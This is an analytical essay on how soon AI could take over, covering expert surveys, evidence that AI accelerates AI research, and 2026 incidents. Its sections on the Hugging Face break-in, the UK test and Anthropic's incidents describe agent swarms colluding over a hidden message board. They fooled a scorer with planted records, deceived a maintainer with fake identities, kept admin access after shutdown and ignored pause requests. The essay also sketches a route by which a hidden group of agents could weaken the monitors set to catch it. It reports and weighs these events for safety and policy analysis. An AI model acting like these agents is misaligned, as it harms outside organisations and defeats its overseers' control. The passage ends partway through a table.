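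The Forecasting Research Institute's question is stricter than its medians suggest. It asked when most of the panel would agree that such an AI existed and was on sale at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI that could run a botnet from inside a company's data centre would not count. The medians also assume that the milestone arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. If the panel's medians are treated as one person's view, dropping that assumption moves the date by which the milestone has an even chance of arriving from 2050 to about 2057. The same answers give roughly a 20% chance by 2039. Predictions of a panel's verdict are also easy to misreport, and the institute had to revise its first report on the panel after a reader spotted such an error.

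There are problems with the researchers' survey too. Only about 15% of those invited took part in 2023, though most groups responded at similar rates. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps involve judgment (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that some respondents may not have thought about the questions carefully, and points out that being good at AI research doesn't make someone good at forecasting AI. A reader of AI Impacts' summary of the results made the more basic objection that AI could kill everyone before reaching either milestone. Amodei's botnet, for example, would need to be very good at hacking but could be hopeless at most other jobs.

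Outsiders' views seem closer to the developers' on the danger itself. Alexander reports that in Grace's 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. The question had no deadline, so the answers support the developers' concern but not their dates. Such answers also depend on wording. In the 2023 survey, the median was 5% for AI causing such an outcome, but 10% among people asked about it happening because humans could not control AI, even though that is only one way AI could cause it.

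Anthropic's own survey compares its staff with the public. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that over half of the staff think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current job by 2030, compared with 5% of American workers. 박 (2026) describes the methods in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*. A polling firm questioned 10,980 American adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers to match the population. Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff internally, without weighting. Respondents estimated when AI would be technically able to match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery, whether or not anyone would use it for them.

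Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of the public answered "don't know". The researchers excluded these people, and counting them would lower the public's 39% for a Nobel-level discovery to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option, which may make them look more certain than they are. When the firm repeated the poll with 7,613 adults in September, the public's 39% had risen to 44%. Neither group was asked about takeover. They largely agreed about what AI can already do and disagreed mainly about how fast it will advance.

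## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Amodei and Pachocki both claim that AI is already helping to build better AI and that progress will therefore get faster. The developers' short deadlines depend mostly on this claim. Someone who rejects it can still expect powerful AI eventually, but has much less reason to expect it by 2028.

Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that building a frontier model takes computing power, data and research work, and that AI directly speeds up only the research work. At OpenAI, agents now carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction and solve many of the technical problems that researchers used to bring to each other, while people choose the priorities. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AI at Anthropic cannot yet make highly significant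 contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model. However, researchers there told METR of "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions could come soon.

Researchers also can't shorten some of the work, such as training runs, by thinking faster. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs last three to four months, according to a LessWrong comment (gw, 2026, *gw's Shortform*).

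### Two small models of the speed-up

Suppose a research project used to take people 100 hours. AI now does 75 hours of that work ten times faster, in 7.5 hours, and people still spend 25 hours on the rest. The project now takes 32.5 hours, so it is about 3.1 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would be only 4 times faster. The work left to people has gone from 25% of the project's hours to 77%, so further gains depend mainly on whether AI can take over some of that work.

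The second model adds computing power, on the assumption that progress depends equally on labour and compute. The speed of progress is then proportional to the square root of their product. If labour rises fourfold and the number of chips stays the same, the speed only doubles, because four times as many researchers are competing to run experiments on the same machines. When the two models are combined, a 3.1-fold gain in research labour makes progress about 1.75 times as fast.

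The equal weighting is an assumption. If labour mattered less, with an exponent of a quarter, quadrupling it would make progress only 1.4 times as fast. But as long as compute matters at all, AI has to speed up research work by much more than a factor of two to double the speed of progress. Linch compares this to the Manhattan Project, which would not have finished in half the time if its physicists had thought twice as fast.

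Neither model is recursive yet. Recursive growth requires each improvement in AI to speed up research by more than the next improvement gets harder to find. Suppose that every doubling of AI's ability doubles research labour, while the supply of chips is fixed, and that progress then becomes √2, or about 1.41, times faster. If each doubling requires 1.2 times as much progress as the last, because researchers have already found the easiest ideas, it takes 85% as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, an infinite series of doublings would take about six and a half years in total, which is an intelligence explosion, at least on paper. If each doubling instead requires 1.6 times as much progress as the last, it takes 13% longer, and progress slows down even though AI does more and more of the research.

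Evidence that AI has made research faster, even twice as fast, does not show that the feedback loop sustains itself. That also depends on how quickly ideas at the frontier get harder to find, for which outsiders have no good measurement, and on the supply of chips, since steady growth in that supply would make an intelligence explosion easier to reach.

### What the main figures measure

Five figures come up repeatedly in this argument.

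| Figure | What it measures | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday at OpenAI, August 2026 | Activity | OpenAI alone |
| Contributors at Anthropic merging 8 times as much code a day, spring 2026 | Activity | Anthropic alone |
| Software tasks that take people about 12 hours, Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | Ability at set tasks | Outside tests of a public model |
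| Benchmark scores at Anthropic rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Progress | Anthropic's data, with outside analysis |
| Pretraining loss at OpenAI falling 7 times as fast since February 2026 | Progress in one stage of training | OpenAI's data, with outside analysis |

OpenAI wrote that its research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays "of effort" for each workday of human labour. Kahn restated this as more than three days of research *output*, which is a much stronger claim. If an agent's day were worth a researcher's, OpenAI would have 4.1 times its human labour, and the square-root model would predict that progress had doubled. But an agent's day may be worth less, because agents do the tasks that people can specify well, and several may work on something that one good researcher would have skipped.

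OpenAI's other figures have the same limitation. In mid-August each researcher was running more experiments than at any time since the company started counting in January 2025. The median researcher spent more than $600 a day on computing for agents, and the top tenth spent at least $7,000, or about $1.75 million over a working year. This spending shows that OpenAI thinks agents are worth paying for, but also that they are expensive to run. Every chip an agent uses is also unavailable for training or experiments.

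Anthropic gave an equivalent figure in its own report on recursive self-improvement. Its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI, according to METR's *Notes*, a list of the organisation's informal research updates. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argues that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have made the company's researchers more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree.

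The dispute is about how well extra code can replace other work. Suppose coding used to take half a researcher's time, and every piece of code requires a fixed amount of thinking. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could produce only twice as much code. An eightfold rise means people are using code differently, perhaps by testing ideas they would once have settled by argument. One reader of Kwa's post gave the example of a team that tries out many more product ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before. In that case, most of the extra code would add very little.

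Researchers' own estimates of how much faster they work are not much help either. These have ranged from about twofold to fourfold, and the people who collected them urge caution. In May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR said that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing reply as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence, but thought the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before automating it completely.

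### Longer tasks

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on tasks mostly in software and AI engineering, then gave the same tasks to AI models. If a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take the experts an hour, its 50% time horizon is one hour. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

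Time horizons have since been growing faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on a later update, puts the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old rate.

The newest measurements are also the least precise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do nearly everything in the test, which left few very long tasks to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. For some of those tasks, METR had only guessed how long people would take. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, again found that abilities relevant to AI research were improving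 rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

Longer horizons make faster research more plausible, but they do not measure research speed. A test task has a clear goal and usually an automatic check, and work that passes the check may not be good enough for real use. In March, METR found that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

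### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence of actual progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal benchmark results, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

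METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. These estimates cover only well-specified tasks, and METR does not know how far they apply to messier work.

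METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this guess implies that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which requires three times the research labour in the square-root model. The imaginary laboratory where AI does 75% of the tasks ten times faster would fit this figure quite well, although other combinations of task share and speed-up would fit too.

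The result surprised some well-informed people. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. The team's surprise makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased the result.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders cannot check it. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might hold research back. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That conclusion is worrying if right, but readers have to take it on trust. Anthropic also dropped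 a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

### One speed-up or the start of many

Critics of METR's interpretation mostly accept that Anthropic sped up but doubt that AI caused it. In late 2024, AI companies began training models with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the developer rewards success, so that it learns to reason at length before answering. Progress across the industry roughly doubled in speed at about that time. In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running thread, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that this speedup was mainly at OpenAI. Anthropic had a similar speedup in late 2025, which might have come from the same change in training methods, made later. Nobody credited coding agents with the first speedup because they were not yet good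 enough.

METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. When it included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4, as would be expected if Anthropic had been catching up. METR also suggests two other explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

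Epoch AI also found that capabilities began improving faster around the time reasoning models arrived, but one of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure is based on a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have not focused their recent training on such conditions, so some of the acceleration on the other measures may reflect what companies chose to train for.

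On another reading, AI plays a smaller part in the speedup. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times faster than before, fits the data well.

These explanations fit the same data but predict different future progress. A new training method raises the speed of progress once, but if AI is responsible, each better model should raise it again. A second acceleration at Anthropic in 2027, with no new method to explain it, would therefore be strong evidence for the feedback loop. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, though one measured change of speed cannot show whether it does.

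Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which is met when capabilities improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Shortly before going public, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the review, thinks Anthropic has already met the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

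### The fall in pretraining loss

The most dramatic number comes from the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. During pretraining a model learns to predict the next token in a text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

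Perplexity expresses the loss as roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. If the loss is in natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%. So "seven times faster" partly reflects how slow the earlier decline was. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 differed little from GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

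This slow start suggests an explanation that doesn't require AI to have sped up research. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and used computing power that had built up in the meantime. Greg Brockman described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. gw does not claim to have proved this account but thinks METR should have included it as the baseline hypothesis. It explains the timing well, and nothing in the published data rules it out.

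Better data could also lower the loss. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. By 2025, better data had cut the computing power needed to reach the same performance by a factor of 12, while better model designs had cut it by a factor of only 3.7. They warn that data may matter less for large models. AI could still play a role, since automated researchers might be good at testing which data work best.

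The measurement is also in doubt. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the acceleration ranges from fourfold to tenfold, depending on how METR fits the trend. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly.

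The faster fall in loss also has not produced a matching acceleration in what OpenAI's finished models can do. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own shows a break at the same time. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, and that this can improve while loss barely changes. For example, Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), counts this among the drawbacks of using loss to set limits on AI.

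The figure of seven is good evidence that pretraining at OpenAI is improving again after a long lull, but weak evidence that AI is the cause. It therefore does not measure how fast AI is progressing in general.

### Choosing what to research

If compute is the scarce resource, a laboratory gains most from choosing the right experiments, and AI seems to be worse at choosing experiments than at running them. Expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote in Kapoor and colleagues' tests of open-ended research, which is some evidence of this weakness, though a paper can be rejected for reasons other than a badly chosen question.

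AI agents' poor judgement may slow capabilities research less than safety research. An agent with enough chips can try ten training methods and keep the one with the lowest loss, but researchers have no comparable measure of whether a model would stay honest in an untested situation. AI could therefore speed up capabilities research well before it speeds up safety research, which would be a problem for Pachocki's plan to rely on automated alignment researchers.

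## What the incidents of 2026 show about takeover

Faster research would give AI systems new abilities, but it would not show that they would use those abilities against people. The best evidence on that comes from tests that went wrong in the summer of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, each reported that AI agents had attacked outsiders when nobody intended them to. To judge how close these incidents came to a takeover, it helps to list what one would require:

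- a harmful aim, or so little regard for limits that the AI harms people while pursuing an ordinary aim;
- coordination, if no single agent could do the job alone;
- capability, which here mostly means skill at breaking into well-defended computers;
- persistence, or keeping its access after people notice and try to remove it;
- reach into systems that people depend on, such as power grids, hospitals and banks.

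One system, or one group of agents, must meet all five conditions at the same time. Combining the coordination from one incident with the deception from another overstates how many of the conditions any single incident met.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 7 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent received software with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data called a flag. The test's creators meant every target to be breakable this way, but they estimate that 30% to 40% are not. OpenAI wanted the agents to work separately and without internet access.

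Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, and their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reconstructs what happened next. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found a place where it could leave messages for other agents. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

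Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automatic scorer to disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag improperly, so much of the board's effort went into finding ways to fool the scorer. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find private data that would reveal how the scorer worked.

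About 700 agents joined the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that were active at the time and had already been on the board for at least four hours. OpenAI found that they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some private data. None of this helped them on the test, because OpenAI's version checked only whether the flag was correct.

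Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in login details or infrastructure that might be useful to the group later. An agent could have several motives, and learning about the scorer was the main one for about 60 of them, whereas early press accounts said that the agents wanted to steal answers. None of the motives in the classification was lasting power over people, but gathering access in case it proves useful could serve almost any aim.

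Yann LeCun's claim that the agents did exactly what they had been asked to do doesn't fit this record. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that the task was impossible and that its peers were already attacking, and concluded, "We should continue." One agent did refuse to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher from a hacked system. But in about 1,300 transcripts, at most six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

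### How devoted was the swarm?

In his September essay, Amodei described the swarm as "a fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. Some agents did risk failing their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

The transcripts also show agents often weighing the risk to their own scores. Many of those that volunteered believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one of the risky experiments prepared its own version, but deleted it after estimating a more than 10% chance that the experiment would ruin its score. Agents also overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. Hundreds of agents did organise themselves without any human arranging it, though "fanatically devoted" is too strong a description.

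OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces this behaviour to training. The company had taught models to work together on shared tasks, and it believes they generalised this to situations where it wanted them kept apart. It later found that unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. If OpenAI is right, developers can probably train models out of this behaviour, but only if they notice it. That training might also inadvertently teach agents to communicate in ways that are harder to detect.

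### What it took to stop them

The agents' persistence matters most for Amodei's forecast, and the evidence on it is mixed. Agents had left each other notes since May, and one OpenAI team noticed some of them late that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the agents' improvised message board, but they decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity overloaded a system, and the repair erased their messages. Two days later, the agents had found another way to write to each other.

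Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but by then the attack was fading. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents had stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect an outside process killed them but don't know what it was. The attack therefore shows little about how well defenders would have coped with the agents at full strength.

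On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems. The same day, agents took control of a cluster of the company's research computers. An alert finally led OpenAI to stop the tests. The company removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July it found one more version still running.

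So some of the access the agents gained had lasted longer than the agents themselves. But OpenAI regained control within days of understanding the problem, because the agents were running on its own computers. A botnet spread across the internet would have no single owner who could do the same.

This account of the later events comes from OpenAI itself, since the company limited the outside investigation to the period up to 13 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though the investigators wrote that they had disclosed any removal that mattered to their conclusions. Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong objected to these limits. They also objected that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, since agents running on that model had joined the attack.

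### The UK test

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a smaller case with more deliberate deception of people. Between 25 and 28 July, the institute ran seven models through hacking exercises 122 times, with internet access on and the developers' filters against hacking off. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left for them.

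In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the institute's monitoring flagging the unusual traffic, but by then the misbehaviour had gone on for three days.

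AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it was unclear whether models trained to behave well needed this instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt cannot fully explain the misbehaviour, since agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

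In its August report, AISI described the evidence as mixed on how far Mythos 5 had believed it was in a fictional test. If the model took the maintainer for a character in an exercise, its deception is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real. AISI also cautioned that it had seen only a few such events, under very specific conditions, and could not yet say how likely they were under other conditions.

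### The incidents at Anthropic and Meta

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. According to ABC7 Los Angeles, Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model entered the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a mistake in the set-up of an outside company's test environment, which gave the models internet access.

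Anthropic later counted four incidents, all in tests from the same partner. In these tests, Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so it may have attacked real organisations believing they were imaginary. The attacks show capability, but they are much weaker evidence that Claude disregards limits. To look for similar cases, Anthropic then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. Claude found nothing else as severe.

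Meta reported a case in early August in which a model found ways around another company's security. The Associated Press described it in one sentence, which gives too little information to grade the incident. Less serious misbehaviour seems to be common. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies. This supports Amodei's view that the problem isn't confined to OpenAI.

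| Condition | Hugging Face attack | UK test | Anthropic's incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful aim or disregard of limits | Disregard: many agents knew the attack was outside their task | Probable disregard: the model deceived people, but may have thought them fictional | Doubtful: the tests described a simulation |
| Coordination | Strong but disorderly: about 700 agents | Slight: agents reused others' accounts | Not shown |
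| Capability | Enough to break into one technology company | Not enough to get past a careful maintainer | Enough to enter three organisations |
| Persistence | Partial: some access outlasted the agents that won it | None after discovery | Not shown |
| Reach into vital systems | None | None | Not shown |

The last row is the weakest. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that in May Claude Mythos became the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. If that is right, agents have some of the skills needed to disrupt a factory or power station, but no agent has yet disrupted a real one.

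### Reasons for calm, and the replies

People who play the incidents down point out that the testers had switched safeguards off. OpenAI's agents ran without the filters and monitoring that protect its products, and Wijk and colleagues think the filters would likely have blocked many steps of the attack. This is good reason to expect fewer such incidents among ordinary customers. But filters don't change what a model tries to do, and companies will keep running unfiltered models internally to measure their abilities. Some customers have unfiltered models too. Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited security partners without the filters built into Fable 5, its more widely available sibling, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

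Critics also blame the tests. A commenter on LessWrong wanted OpenAI to retire ExploitGym because impossible tasks are well known to provoke cheating. OpenAI's figures support this. Before July, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. But customers also ask for impossible things, usually without realising it, and an agent that responds by breaking into another company is dangerous whether or not the task was fair.

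Nobody disputes that the damage was small, but how reassuring that is depends on the reason. AISI wrote that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance, which would not reliably stop a more capable agent. At Hugging Face, the main coordinators stopped for unknown reasons before anyone locked them out. The damage was therefore limited partly by good defences and perhaps partly by luck.

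The attack was real, although Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who halted the WannaCry worm in 2017, suspected a publicity exercise. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes him calling OpenAI's first announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He may have been right about the tone, but Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the attack as the first publicly known case of AI agents planning and carrying out such an attack by themselves. California has also sued OpenAI over the attack, which makes a publicity exercise less plausible.

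The best argument for calm is that the agents were trying to get a good score, and an agent with only that goal has no obvious reason to keep control of other people's computers after reaching it. Cotra, one of the investigators, replies in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the agents could easily have been much sneakier if they had been trying to fool people instead of an automatic scorer. At least 7% of the transcripts contained false records that agents had planted while testing ways to fool the scorer, and human investigators were reading the same transcripts. She is right that the same techniques could be used on people. But an agent seeking only a score is still more likely to carry out a short, destructive attack than a long occupation, and Amodei forecast a *persistent* botnet.

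### From one company to the whole internet

Amodei's forecast starts from the Hugging Face swarm and adds 6 to 12 months of progress. It therefore assumes that capabilities will grow fast enough in that time, that later agents will be about as misaligned as the swarm, and that defences won't catch up.

The attack is poor evidence of rapid growth in AI capabilities. In *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, an analyst who had studied ExploitGym closely thought that breaking into Hugging Face required no more hacking skill than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were already known to have. The surprise was that agents used this skill without being told to. Evidence of rapid growth has to come from elsewhere, such as METR's time horizons, which at their recent pace would roughly triple over the first 6 months of Amodei's window.

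The ability to complete longer tasks would help a swarm, but it is hard to estimate how many machines that would let it hijack. The 41 servers at Hugging Face did the same job, so one flaw could give access to many of them. To grow from 41 machines to 10 million, a swarm would have to double about 18 times, across equipment from many makers. One flaw in very common software could provide most of that growth. The Conficker worm infected millions of computers from 2008 without any AI, so the scale isn't far-fetched. Numa Dhamani doubts that anyone could seize a network as varied as the whole internet, but Rahul Madduluri's point about widely used suppliers suggests that a swarm could do enormous damage without seizing all of it.

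The assumption about misalignment could be wrong in either direction. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never intended to release. OpenAI has since withdrawn that model and tightened its alignment requirements, so the next large swarm may be better behaved. But the rest of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public.

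"Similar misalignment" may also not be enough for the forecast to come true. The July agents ran on computers that OpenAI was paying for, and they stopped when OpenAI ended their runs. To hold a botnet for months, a swarm would need an aim that outlasted its task and computing power that its developer could not switch off. Rob T. Lee's remark about the cost of running a swarm is therefore more serious than it first appears. A swarm could try to steal computing power, but the July attack did not demonstrate that ability.

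Defenders are improving too. OpenAI has restricted internet access and expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning, and AISI is building monitors that can block an agent as it acts. Both had obvious mistakes to correct, which makes early progress easier. But Kapoor and Narayanan think better agents may shift the advantage to attackers. Watching a swarm is also expensive. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of AI to study a single week of activity, and the model doing the analysis often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was examining. Defenders would need to fix that problem before relying on AI to monitor other AI.

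Cotra wrote in late August that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to a takeover. She expects that by about the end of February 2027, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company. Such a group could recruit later models and weaken the systems meant to catch it. It might eventually control the company's research, and so gain power over governments and armies that had come to depend on the company's models.

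This route avoids the problem of computing power because the company would keep paying for it, and the events of 19 July show that agents can gain control of some of a developer's own machines. But it requires much more concealment than the July agents showed. They made little effort to hide from people and were active enough to crash a system. "More than 50%" is an impression, not measured on any scale, and the remaining steps, especially the dependence of governments and armies, may be the slowest.

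The incidents therefore support a narrower warning than Amodei's. Large numbers of agents can already cooperate to attack an outside company without anyone directing them, and with another year's progress they could plausibly do serious damage before anyone stopped them. Nobody has yet tested whether they would try to keep what they had taken, or whether they could keep it against people determined to remove them.

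Another escape from a badly sealed test would add little support for the warning of an early takeover, because this already happened in July. The warning would be much more convincing if agents kept going after they had secured their test scores, moved to computers outside their developer's control, or hid from people looking for them. The same behavior in an ordinary product with its filters on would remove most of the reasons for calm.

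Evidence against the warning is harder to collect, since a year without reported incidents might only mean that companies had kept incidents private or that agents had learned to hide. One way to collect it would be to rerun scenarios like AISI's on newer models. If more capable models stopped attacking even when they showed no sign of suspecting a test, the assumption of similar misalignment would become less plausible. It would become even less plausible if agents that came across a message board like the one in July began reporting it to a human.

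## If the warnings might be right, how soon should rules come?

Suppose a legislator finds the evidence inconclusive and thinks that AI capable of takeover is equally likely to arrive in any of the next twenty years. On average she expects it in ten years, but her view also implies a 15% chance that it arrives within three. Being unsure of the date therefore isn't a reason to wait. She also has to consider how much harm regulating too early or too late would do, and how long a law takes to start working.

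### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at the University of Aston in Britain, explained why it is hard to time rules for a new technology. He wrote that a society can control a technology in its early stages but doesn't yet know enough about the harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

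Rules written early can miss what comes next. When the European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release, the draft had no rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators had to add them later. Rules can also come too late for open models, since no law can recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can reverse. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its control cost. Where nobody could estimate this in advance, he favoured options with low fixed costs, because a society loses less if they turn out badly. He also saw competition as an obstacle, because rivals concentrate on getting ahead on one path and stop examining the alternatives. AI developers describe their own race in much the same way.

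This advice assumes that people survive their mistakes and can correct them, which a permanent takeover would rule out. People who fear takeover therefore have a reason to regulate AI on weaker evidence than they would want for, say, a new type of power station.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, suggests considering what people know about a risk separately from what they can do about it. It counts "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest things to manage, and that phrase describes AI well. The distinction is useful because a legislature can pass laws that mainly produce knowledge at a different time from laws that mainly preserve control.

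### What each mistake costs

A legislature can err by restricting AI needlessly or by acting too late. To compare these errors, suppose Amodei's botnet would do $300 billion of damage, in line with his "hundreds of billions". A light law requires disclosure and incident reports. It costs the frontier companies $200 million over three years and prevents 2% of the damage, because somebody notices a warning sign in time. A strict law requires government approval before training. It costs $30 billion over the same period, mostly through delayed products, and prevents half the damage. The table adds the cost of each law to the damage a legislator should still expect, in billions of dollars.

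| Chance of the botnet within three years | No law | Light law | Strict law | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
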